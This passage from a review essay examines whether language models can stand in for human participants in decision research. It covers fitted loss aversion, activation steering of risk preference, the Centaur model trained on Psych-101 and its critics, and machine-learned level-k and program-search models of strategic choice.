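The GPT-4o result is encouraging but narrow. The abstract included sentences about loss aversion as well as the number, and it described people in general, not the agent. GPT-4o's loss aversion was only 1.52 when the prompt contained the full text of the review that reported 1.96, so a longer description weakened the effect. Neither model took the quality of the evidence into account, since a made-up experiment with 43 participants influenced them as much as one with 10,583.

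Wang, Li and Chen generated choices from several formulas, including prospect theory with a loss aversion of 2.25. They put up to 40 of these choices into the prompt as examples of the desired preference for smaller models, with seven or eight billion parameters. The examples did not make the models better at choosing as the formula would, but fine-tuning on such choices did.

A capable language model can apply a loss-aversion value of 2.25 to a coin flip, but so can a line of code. The language model is useful for judgments the formula doesn't cover, such as whether a pay rise smaller than last year's counts as a gain or a loss. A test on plain coin flips can't show whether the stated value still governs the choice in those cases.

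### Fitting prospect theory to a model's choices

Checking a stated value also assumes that prospect theory describes the model well enough for a fitted value to mean something. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on seven models. They used 35 pairs of lotteries from Tanaka and colleagues' study in Vietnam, and sampled each choice 256 times. They told the models not to calculate expected values, or switched off their reasoning. They counted a fit as reliable if the predicted choice shares were off by no more than 0.20 on average and the theory improved on random guessing by a set margin.

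| Chooser | Loss aversion | Average error | Reliable fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.33 | no |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.16 | yes |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.05 | yes |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.91 | 0.26 | no |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.21 | 0.16 | yes |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.00 | 0.12 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 0.13 | yes |
| People (Tanaka and colleagues) | 2.63 | | |

The most human-looking loss aversion among the models, 1.91, comes from a model whose choices prospect theory doesn't fit. The theory fits Qwen 2.5 7B with the smallest error, but that model's loss aversion is 0.01, which would mean that it ignores losses almost entirely. None of the seven models had both a good fit and a human-like value.

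Some of the spread may come from the method. The choice formula that Wang, Lin and colleagues used has no parameter for precision (the η of quantal response), so it can fit a model that chooses very consistently or very erratically only by changing the other parameters, including loss aversion. Adding a precision parameter does not fully solve the problem. Ge and colleagues point out that when every outcome is a loss, greater loss aversion and greater decisiveness have the same effect on choices and can't be told apart. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) describes a related problem in its joint fits to gains, losses and mixed gambles, where the loss-aversion estimate also depends on how consistently the model chooses between losses. Two studies can therefore report different values for the same model without either having made a mistake.

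Other theories may fit language models' choices better than prospect theory. Wang, Li and Chen compared a wide range of utility functions, including prospect theory's, on choices between lotteries, and prospect theory's was not the best for any of their six models. The best function predicted 94 percent of the choices made by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but only 60 percent of those made by a reasoning model built on the same Llama. Guessing would predict 50 percent.

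Wang, Lin and colleagues then replaced the stated probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely" and "somewhat unlikely". They first matched each phrase to a number for each model, by finding the probability at which the model was indifferent between the two. The models ranked the phrases much as people do. The researchers then rewrote the lotteries using the phrases closest to the original odds. Risk preference stayed fairly stable in most models, but loss aversion and probability weighting shifted considerably, and some estimates for the smallest models reached the limit of the permitted range. Estimates for the larger models shifted less but were still not stable. A little of this movement is expected, because the phrases could only approximate the original odds.

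Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, seems at first to contradict this, since he concludes that prospect theory emerges in language models from the language they learn. He tested five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on seven invented scenarios, each framed once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. Every scenario had a safe, a moderate and a risky option with the same expected value. In two military crises, the models took more risk when facing losses, as the theory predicts. In one of these, a border dispute, the models chose to match the opponent's move instead of negotiating in 75 percent of answers to the loss version, compared with 32 percent for the gain version.

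Other scenarios did not follow the theory. In a business merger scenario, framing the choice as a gain or a loss made almost no difference. In a story about changing careers, the effect reversed for every model: they chose the safe option 87 percent of the time under the threat of loss and 42 percent of the time when there was something to gain. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematics, without the story, the pattern disappeared.

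The strongest effect came from a story about a championship game, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The models chose the all-out attack in 86 percent of answers to the loss version and 1 percent of answers to the gain version. However, the game is tied in the gain version, while the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left in the loss version. A coach who cares only about winning should gamble when that far behind, regardless of how he feels about losses.

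Payne fitted no parameters, so his results can't be compared numerically with those of Wang, Lin and colleagues, but the two sets of results are compatible. Payne found patterns that depend on the kind of story, and Wang, Lin and colleagues found parameters that depend on how the prompt expresses the odds. Models seem to have learned how people tend to talk about risk in particular situations rather than a single set of preferences. Payne notes that people's attitudes to risk also vary with context, so some of this variation may be realistic. Finding out how much would require testing people on the same material, which neither study did. A check on numerical coin flips therefore doesn't show whether writing "loss aversion 2.25" into a prompt will have the intended effect in a negotiation or a medical decision described in words.

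### Steering risk preference through activations

A researcher who has access to a model's weights can try to change its attitude to risk without mentioning risk in the prompt. While a model processes text, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer modifies. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations h at a chosen layer:

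h_steered = h + c · v

Here v is the vector and c sets the strength and direction. The weights do not change, and setting c to zero restores the original model.

The hard part is finding a vector that represents risk preference. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, derived one from the choices of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They had it choose between two gambles over $0, $50 and $100, kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one, and repeated this 3,000 times. Gambles the model prefers survive longer and so appear more often, which gives a map of its preferences. The researchers then recorded the model's activations while it judged how appealing each gamble was, and used regression to find which activations predicted a gamble's position on this map. They used the regression coefficients as the steering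 vector.

They tested the vector on four choices like those Kahneman and Tversky used, such as an 80 percent chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000. Adding the vector made the model more willing to take the risky option, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A vector computed in a more common way, from the difference between the model's activations for words like "danger" and words like "safety", had little effect. The vector derived from choices also changed how risky the model rated 150 everyday activities, as well as the model's wording. With the vector added, the model completed a sentence about tapping into a cable television connection by calling it "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts.

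This gives finer control than an adjective in a prompt, because c can take any value. But Zhu, Yan and Griffiths did not fit c to human choices, and no value of c is known to correspond to a loss aversion of 2.25. The vector pushes the model towards or away from risk across all four choices, so changing c alone cannot turn a uniform attitude to risk into the human fourfold pattern. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths also found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory resembled the model's own map of preferences.

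The method works only on models whose weights are available, which excludes GPT-4o and most of the others that researchers use as simulated participants. Researchers also have to find the best layer by trial, which was layer 39 for choices between gambles and layer 8 for ratings of everyday risks. Steering can fail altogether for other traits. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which the effect varied greatly between behaviours and was sometimes the opposite of what the researchers intended.

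## Fine-tuning a language model on human choices

Fine-tuning a model on records of what people chose requires no theory of choice. In Gao and colleagues' tests of the 11–20 game, it was the only method that matched the students' choices, though they tested the model on its own training data. A more ambitious approach is to train a model on enough different experiments that it can predict what people will do in new ones. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

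Centaur predicts a new participant's next choice better than psychologists' formal models of the same tasks. Much of this advantage seems to come from having the participant's earlier choices as input, and Centaur is less reliable when it simulates a whole session on its own. Its training data contained few, if any, games against other players.

### How Centaur learns from experiments

The training data, called Psych-101, come from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues rewrote the experiments by hand as plain text, with one document for each participant's whole session. Each document begins with the instructions and then lists, in order, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. Special brackets mark each choice. For example, the instructions may explain that two slot machines, B and C, pay out points. The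 next lines record that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and got nothing.

The base model is Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Binz and colleagues kept those weights fixed and added small trainable parts called low-rank adapters. Llama's layers repeatedly multiply an input X by a matrix of weights W. With an adapter, the output Y becomes

Y = XW + α X L₁ L₂

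where α sets the adapter's strength. L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows, so they contain few numbers, although their product is as large as W. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers, while the two adapter matrices together contain about 131,000. Over the whole model, the adapters add 0.15 percent to the number of weights, or roughly 100 million.

Training adjusts the adapters so the model gives higher probabilities to the keys people pressed. The loss for each choice is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that choice. The loss is 0.22 when p is 80 percent and 2.30 when p is 10 percent. The model reads the instructions, options and outcomes, but only the choices count towards the loss. Psych-101 has about 24 text fragments for every choice, so without this restriction the model would have spent most of its training learning to write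 instructions and descriptions of outcomes. Binz and colleagues went through the data only once, because longer training led to overfitting.

### Tests on new people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment to compare Centaur with 14 formal models, including a version of prospect theory and several models of learning from rewards. They then tested on experiments outside Psych-101. The table gives the average loss per choice, so lower is better.

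| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of 64 percent (e^−0.44) to what a new participant did. The formal models gave 57 percent and Llama gave 56 percent. Centaur beat the formal models in every experiment but one.

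The new story was applied to the two-step task, in which a first choice leads, with some uncertainty, to one of two places, and a second choice there may earn a reward. The task shows whether people plan ahead or just repeat rewarded choices. Psych-101 contains a version with spaceships, while the test version used magic carpets. Psych-101 has no task with exactly three slot machines, though it has some with more. The logical reasoning test differed most from the training data, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately left such problems out.

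The comparison puts the formal models at a disadvantage. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that each model had to use the same parameter values for everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit them to each person. Centaur also has one set of weights for everybody, but it can read a person's earlier choices and adapt to them. In the new tasks, the formal models kept the parameter values that fitted the most similar experiment in Psych-101. With three slot machines, the formal model scored 0.98, close to the 1.10 for random guessing, probably more because its values do not carry over from two machines to three than because the theory fails.

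Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the person's earlier ones in two tasks, the gambles of choices13k and choices between money now and money later. Despite its training on ten million choices, Centaur then only matched the existing formal models. In a one-shot game such as the 11–20 game, a model never has earlier choices to use.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger collection, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. On tasks that were new to it, Centaur predicted people modestly but consistently better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations on average.

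The size of the base model matters more for new tasks than for familiar ones. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned 14 smaller models on Psych-101. For new participants in familiar experiments, fine-tuning lowered the loss by about 0.19, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion weights lowered it by only 0.02. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the larger models were clearly better, and only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems mainly to help with the kinds of experiment in the training data, while much of a model's performance on other kinds still depends on what the base model learned before fine-tuning.

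### Games against other players

Psych-101 mostly covers learning, memory and individual decisions. Binz and colleagues list economic games among the areas they planned to add, so Centaur had little or no training on the strategic choices that level-k reasoning and quantal response describe.

In repeated two-player games outside the training data, Centaur predicted people's choices significantly better than Llama did, but the paper does not report a comparison with a formal theory of games. In another experiment, participants had to predict moves in four economic games. When Centaur took the participant's place, it was right 64 percent of the time for moves made by people and 35 percent for moves made by an artificial agent. The original participants had also found people easier to predict.

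Psych-201 adds roughly 110 studies, seven of which are economic games, including a game about contributing to a common fund and the matrix games to which Zhu and colleagues fitted neural networks. But the version of Centaur in these tests was trained only on Psych-101.

### Whether the predictions depend on the task

Critics suspect that Centaur relies on patterns in a person's earlier choices and makes little use of the task itself. For example, someone who has pressed J five times in a row may well press it again, whatever the options are. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur predicted better than formal models even when the prompt contained no task. In other tasks, Centaur predicted poorly once they removed the earlier choices.

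Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. Centaur still beat the formal models in all four tasks when they deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to always output J. When they deleted everything except the choices, Centaur still beat the formal models in two. But the original prompts gave better predictions than any altered version, so Centaur was making some use of what they had removed.

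The instruction to output J is a weaker test than it looks. Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, and the transcripts showed participants pressing other keys as well. A good predictor would disregard an instruction that participants were plainly not following.

Oh and Gobet ran a broader test, with eight of their own models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives a change to the prompt:

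R = (log k − loss with the altered prompt) / (log k − loss with the original prompt)

Here k is the number of options, and log k is the loss from guessing. An R of 1 means the change did no harm, and 0 means the model did no better than guessing.

| Prompt | R |
|---|---|
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Vague words such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of what people saw and won | −0.12 |
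| Only the available keys and the earlier choices | −0.26 |

R would have stayed near 1 throughout if the models had relied only on earlier choices. R did not stay near 1, so the strong form of the criticism is wrong for most of these experiments. Instructions matter little, probably because a long record of trials makes the task clear without them. Xie and Zhu's result held in the two tasks that both teams examined, however, so the importance of earlier choices depends on the task.

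The lower figures probably exaggerate how much the models depend on the missing details. The models were not trained on such vague prompts, and a negative R means that they did worse than guessing, so the unfamiliar wording may have skewed their predictions. Training new models on the stripped prompts would give a fairer measure of how well models can predict choices from earlier ones. The test also did not include Centaur itself, which is five times as large as the largest model tested.

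When the original paper appeared, Binz said that Centaur "needs to be externally validated by the research community", as Whalen reported in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*. The 2026 paper is the closest thing to a reply from Binz's group, and it cites the improvement on new tasks as evidence that Centaur generalises. But this improvement can't settle the dispute, because habits such as repeating the last choice may also carry over between tasks.

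### Predicting one choice and simulating a session

In most of these tests, Centaur predicts only a person's next choice, given their real choices so far. A simulated participant has no real choices to draw on, so the model has to make a choice, receive the outcome and add both to its prompt before choosing again, which makes its later choices depend on its own earlier ones.

Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference between predicting a person's choices and simulating them with a model that tends to repeat its last choice. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times, and halfway through, the better machine becomes the worse one. The person notices after a few rounds and switches once. A model that always gives a 95 percent probability to repeating the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, and it assigns the person's actual choices a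 typical probability of 92 percent. When the model generates its own choices, it switches about once every 20 rounds, regardless of what the machines pay. Over many runs, it picks each machine half of the time, both before and after the change, so it fails to reproduce the person's preference for the better machine.

Binz and colleagues let Centaur play a few tasks alone. In the horizon task, players choose between two slot machines and have either one or six free choices. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and they explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. In the two-step task, Centaur varied as people do, planning ahead in some runs, repeating rewarded choices in others, and doing some of both in others.

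Namazova and colleagues found a less favourable result in the horizon task. People explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not, and its choices improved less over the six rounds than people's did. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a simulation can earn as much as people and explore as much on average without changing its behaviour when they do.

Namazova and colleagues also tried the task in which the better slot machine changes halfway. Centaur adapted weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted individual choices less well than Centaur but adapted more realistically when it played alone. The comparison data for this task came from a formal model of learning, not from people. Centaur has been compared with real people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. Participants have to discover an unstated rule for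 sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more mistakes than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

One likely reason for such failures is that errors build up. If the model makes a choice that few people would make, the rest of the session continues from a history unlike those in its training data. This is more likely to happen in longer sessions, so accurate prediction of the next choice is weak evidence that a model can replace participants in a long experiment.

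### Prediction without mechanism

Other critics would object even if the simulations were perfect. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to describe mental processes, and that doing so rules out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. A network like Centaur could learn to predict that pattern as easily as the real one. Orr and colleagues therefore call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition.

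*Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks the basic limits of the human mind. In a test by Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues, it recalled up to 256 digits, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025). People usually recall about seven. A language model can copy digits from its prompt without holding them in anything like human memory. Psych-101 includes experiments on remembering digits, but Centaur evidently did not learn a general limit from them.

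Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question whether Centaur's fine-tuning was necessary. They gave other language models background information about the two-step task but did not fine-tune them on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If models trained in different ways can fit the same choices, a good fit reveals little about how people make them.

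Centaur can still help researchers find what a theory is missing. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of varying reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule explained the choices better than the three rules in the original study, but Centaur predicted them better still. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, which fitted as well as Centaur (71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better).

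Someone who only wants a realistic simulated participant may not need an explanation. Namazova and colleagues compare this goal to that of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But the lack of a mechanism makes it harder to judge where the predictions will stop working. A formal theory can also fail in a new game, but its assumptions are explicit, so a researcher can check whether they still make sense there. To find out whether Centaur's predictions still hold, the researcher needs new human data.

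### Other base models and training data

Centaur started from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Most simulations of participants use chatbots, which developers have trained further to follow instructions or to reason. Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that this further training makes models worse at predicting people, in three model families and across hundreds of experiments. The effect was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The chatbots' most likely answer also matched the person's choice less often, so overconfidence alone does not explain their worse predictions.

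In the same paper, Binz and colleagues tested whether personas help predict individuals by adding details such as a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers to the prompt. These details changed prediction quality by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Kitadai and colleagues made a simulated group more realistic by adding traits to their prompts, but the result from Binz and colleagues is a reason to doubt that such details make each simulated person resemble the real one.

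Oh and Gobet describe several newer models trained on other kinds of data. Socrates was trained on social-science surveys that include respondents' demographic details, Be.FM on behavioural-science data and literature, and HumanLLM on social media. In the Socrates study, the model predicted individual answers better when it was also trained on pairs of contrasting answers to learn which one suited a person with a given background. Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on choices between gambles, rewarding it for correct predictions after it had reasoned in writing. The written reasoning helped make the predictions accurate, whereas in Liu and colleagues' tests, reasoning without such training had made models too rational.

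Training data can also come from a formal theory. Wang, Li and Chen, for example, fine-tuned small models on choices generated by prospect theory and other formulas. This method lets a researcher control the simulated person's preferences and requires no human participants. But the model also learns any errors in how the formula describes human choices, which only human data can correct.

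## Formal models whose parameters or equations are learned from data

Fine-tuning a language model on human choices, as Centaur's developers did, does without theory. Researchers can instead have a formula make every prediction and use machine learning only to fill in what the theory leaves open. This may be the value of a parameter, such as how noisily people play a particular game, or the equation itself, which a language model writes and a computer scores against human data. In simple games, formulas learned in either way predict people better than the textbook theories do, and researchers can inspect them. But they take only numbers as input, so someone must first turn a situation described in words into numbers.

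### A level-k model with a neural network inside

Zhu and colleagues collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 games from 4,673 Americans, who each played 20 games. In every game, two players each choose between two options, and the payoffs are randomly drawn whole numbers from 1 to 50. Participants met a new opponent each time and saw no results until the end, so the data show how people approach an unfamiliar game, not how they learn from playing it.

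The table gives one example from the experiment. The first number in each cell is the participant's payoff and the second is the opponent's.

| | Opponent chooses C | Opponent chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Participant chooses B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

A level-1 participant expects the opponent to choose at random. Against such an opponent, A averages 23.5 points and B averages 24.5, so B is only slightly better. A level-2 participant works out that a level-1 opponent would prefer C, which averages 11 points for the opponent, to D, which averages 4.5. B is clearly the best reply to C.

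Zhu and colleagues' basic model adds noise to both steps. The participant chooses by the quantal response formula with precision η_self, and expects the opponent to choose by the same formula with precision η_other. In this game, the expected utility of A is

EU(A) = p(C) U(17) + p(D) U(30)

Here p(C) and p(D) are the participant's beliefs about the opponent, which depend on η_other and on the level of reasoning. Suppose both precisions are 0.2 and the utility U is just the number of points. The level-2 participant then believes the opponent will choose C with 79 percent probability. The expected score is 29.9 points for B and 19.8 for A, so the participant chooses B 88 percent of the time. If η_self falls to 0.05, the beliefs stay the same, but the participant chooses B only 62 percent of the time.

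The model allows for risk aversion through the utility function U(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / α, in which each additional point adds less utility than the one before. At α = 0.1, the level-1 participant prefers A, because 17 and 30 are closer together than 34 and 15.

Normally the level, the precisions and α have one value each for all games. Zhu and colleagues instead let a neural network set some of them separately for each game:

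η_self = f(the eight payoffs)

The formula turns this η_self into a choice probability as before. Training adjusts the network until the predicted probabilities match the shares of people who chose each option. Levels of reasoning are whole numbers, so for these the network outputs the proportion of players at each level from 0 to 3.

The network has three layers of 300 units and roughly 180,000 weights, compared with Centaur's 70 billion. It is not a language model and takes only the payoff table as input, so it cannot take in an experiment's instructions or a story about the players.

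### How well the models predict

To estimate how much could be predicted, Zhu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the choice shares directly from the payoffs, without using a theory. On the completeness scale, this network scores 100 percent and random guessing scores zero. All scores are for games not used in training.

| Formal model | What varies from game to game | Completeness (%) |
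|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | nothing | 22 |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | nothing | 82 |
| Level 2 with noise, belief noise and risk aversion | nothing | 86 |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | η_self | 91 |
| Level 2 with noise, belief noise and risk aversion | η_self | 94 |
| Level 2 with noise, belief noise and risk aversion | η_self and η_other | 96 |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3, with the same additions | η_self, η_other and the mixture | 97 |

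"Belief noise" means that η_other can differ from η_self. Risk aversion stayed constant across games in every version.

Equilibrium's completeness score of 22 percent (24 in the preprint) is generous. Zhu and colleagues explain in the preprint's supplement that it rests only on R², a measure of how closely the predictions track the choice shares, while the other scores average R² and squared error. Equilibrium's squared error is 0.1625, worse than the 0.0875 for random guessing, which would make its completeness on that measure about −94 percent. Equilibrium often predicts that everybody will choose the same option, so its errors are large whenever people split.

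If a perfect predictor set the 100 percent mark instead of the unconstrained network, the models' scores would drop by only a few points. About 39 people chose in each game, so even a perfect predictor would miss the observed shares a little by chance. A rough calculation from the published errors puts this unavoidable squared error at about 0.004, compared with 0.0073 for the unconstrained network. Measured against a perfect predictor, the level-1 model would score about 79 percent instead of 82, and the level-2 model with game-dependent noise about 92 instead of 96.

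The scores are much weaker evidence about how many steps people reason. With both kinds of noise set by a network, level 3 reached 94 percent, and a quantal response equilibrium, which has no levels, reached 95. By varying η_self, the network can make the formula produce almost any probability on one side of an even split, so the theory mainly determines which option is favoured, and the network determines how strongly. Haile and colleagues raised a similar objection to quantal response equilibrium in general, but this is a real test of the model because the network has to predict η_self for games outside its training data.

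The formula also predicted the choices of new people well. Zhu and colleagues trained the models on the main experiment and tested them on 500 new games played by 1,008 other people. The level-2 model in which a network set both kinds of noise explained 89 percent of the variation in choice shares, compared with 76 percent for the level-1 model with fixed parameters.

The case for keeping a theory is stronger when the setting changes than when a researcher only wants predictions for more games of this kind, which the unconstrained network could provide. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) describes BEAST-GB, which combines machine learning with BEAST, an existing theory of choice. BEAST-GB predicted choices in experimental settings absent from its training data better than human results carried over directly from another setting did. Basing the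 predictions on BEAST helped even where BEAST alone did badly.

### Why play is noisier in some games

Most of the improvement came from letting η_self vary, so people seem to respond much more reliably in some games than in others. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to complexity, meaning how hard it is to form beliefs about the opponent and work out the best reply. They used regression on the network's η_self values to find which features of a game went with noisier play.

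One such feature is excess dissimilarity, which measures how much the better option depends on the opponent's choice. In the example above, the participant's two options differ by 17 points if the opponent chooses C and by 15 if the opponent chooses D, an average of 16. Their average payoffs differ by only 1, so the excess is 15. If one option always gave 10 points more than the other, the excess would be zero and the choice would be easy. Play was also noisier when payoffs varied more and when finding a stable answer took more steps of reasoning. It was less noisy when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff.

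These features form a complexity index that anyone can compute from a payoff table. In games with a high index, choice shares depended less on the difference in expected payoff. People also took longer over these games (a correlation of 0.23 in the second experiment) and were less certain that they had chosen well (0.24). The correlations are small but in the expected direction, and Zhu and colleagues preregistered the second experiment.

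The index only partly captures what the network learned, since its features explain a third of the variation in η_self. The feature with the largest weight is the amount by which the participant's highest possible payoff exceeds the opponent's, which is not obviously a measure of difficulty. Zhu and colleagues included it because concern for others might affect choices, but the model's utility depends only on the participant's own points. If people who stand to gain more than their opponent sometimes give up points to be fair, the model can only represent this as noise. Adding Fehr and Schmidt's inequity terms to the utility would show how much of the apparent noise is due to fairness.

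A value of η estimated in one game can therefore be badly wrong in the next. The same is probably true of a prompt that gives a simulated participant a fixed degree of carelessness. Sampling from the model can reproduce the share of people who choose each option in each game, but every simulated player has the same tendencies, so it cannot produce one person who is careful throughout and another who guesses.

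### Searching for the equation

A network that only sets a formula's parameters can't fix a formula with the wrong structure. Program search can change the structure too. A language model writes a candidate theory as a short computer program, and the computer fits the program's parameters to human choices and scores its predictions. The language model then uses the scores to propose changes. After many rounds, the resulting program predicts choices without the language model.

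*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) applied this to repeated rock-paper-scissors. The human data came from an experiment by Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices in games of up to 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents. Players gained 3 points for a win and lost 1 for a loss. Seven opponents followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time, such as playing whatever beats the other player's last move. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and played to beat the move they predicted. A player who worked out any opponent's pattern could exploit it.

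Four language models played the same opponents: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and open model GPT OSS 120B. Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, Google's program-search system, to find a separate program for each model and one for people. The search began with a program that gave every move a probability of one third, which is the Nash equilibrium, and Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed the changes. Programs scored higher for predicting well and for being simple, measured by the number and variety of operations in the code. Each program could have at most ten adjustable numbers.

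Wang and colleagues compared the programs with the equilibrium, a formal learning model called CS-EWA, and a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one round to the next. In games played by humans, the evolved program predicted significantly better than CS-EWA and about as well as the recurrent network. In games played by the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1, it predicted better than both CS-EWA and the recurrent network.

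CS-EWA may have been an easy formal model to beat. Wang and colleagues built it themselves by extending an older theory, and it learns separately for every combination of both players' last two moves. There are 81 such combinations, so each one occurs fewer than four times on average in a 300-round game.

The programs for people and for language models were not interchangeable. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, a news summary of the study, reports scores for predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves. The program evolved on Gemini's own games scored 0.507, the GPT-5.1 program 0.506, the human program 0.476 and the GPT OSS 120B program 0.403, compared with 0.333 for equilibrium. Each score is roughly the probability that a program typically gave to the actual move. Wang and colleagues refitted each program's parameters to Gemini's moves before scoring it, so the differences come from the programs'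 structure.

For each player, Wang and colleagues interpreted the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the best. All of these programs learn which moves have worked and keep some record of the opponent's moves. The program for humans records only how often the opponent has played each move. The Gemini programs record how often each move follows each other move, and the GPT-5.1 program records what follows each pair of moves. Recording which move follows which is enough to predict an opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, while counting single moves doesn't help because all three are equally common.

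This fits the game results. The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and found the patterns sooner, while GPT OSS 120B did worse as the games went on. Against the fixed-rule opponents, people eventually won about as often as the stronger models. The human program can account for that without a detailed record of the opponent, because it also learns which moves succeed after each combination of the two players' previous moves.

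The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in sophistication for two reasons. Each prompt gave the language model a complete written history of the game and told it to consider the opponent's strategy, while people had to remember the results of earlier rounds. The program for human players also uses the same parameter values for everyone. If only some people tracked sequences, the best single program for the group might still be simple. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that expert players would probably model their opponents in more detail.

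As a check, Wang and colleagues had each program choose moves and compared the win rates with those of the real players. The rates were close, especially against the fixed-rule opponents. But the researchers replayed recorded games, so the program continued from a real player's history in every round. Like Centaur, it might do worse when it has to continue from its own moves.

### AutoBM in three kinds of game

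In *Automated Human Strategic Behavior Modeling via Large Language Models*, Xie, Yu and colleagues introduce AutoBM, a system that searches over written theories instead of code. One language model, Qwen2.5-Max, lists the terms of an equation with a reason for each. Another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, translates the list into code, and the computer fits the parameters. Qwen then examines which choices the equation predicted badly and which terms helped. In each of 20 rounds, it writes five new equations by recombining successful terms and five more by trying new ideas.

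Xie and colleagues tested AutoBM on offers in 38,287 ultimatum games, on 500 rock-paper-scissors matches of 50 rounds, and on 17,237 bids by buyers in an auction where buyers and sellers trade continuously for 150 seconds. The table gives the average loss per choice, so lower is better. The size of the loss depends on how finely the possible choices are divided, so losses can't be compared across columns. FunSearch and BoxLM are earlier search methods that also use language models.

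| Model | Ultimatum offers | Rock-paper-scissors | Auction bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBM | 5.306 | 1.074 | 4.788 |
| BoxLM | 5.476 | 1.091 | 5.056 |
| FunSearch | 5.608 | 1.094 | 4.986 |
| Existing formula after one revision by a language model | 5.724 | 1.092 | 5.652 |
| Best existing formula | 5.954 | 1.095 | 6.037 |

AutoBM's equation for ultimatum offers gave people's real offers about 1.9 times as much probability on average (e^0.648) as the best existing formula, Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. For auction bids the ratio was about 3.5, but the existing formulas were weak baselines. Xie and colleagues chose this auction partly because researchers had hardly modelled human bidding in it. In rock-paper-scissors the ratio was only 1.02, and AutoBM predicted the player's next move correctly 44 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the best existing formula and 33 percent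 for guessing. Xie and colleagues did not include an unconstrained neural network, so the completeness of these equations is unknown.

In the ultimatum game, the best equation gives each offer a probability proportional to exp(u), as in quantal response. If o is the sum to divide and a is the share offered, then

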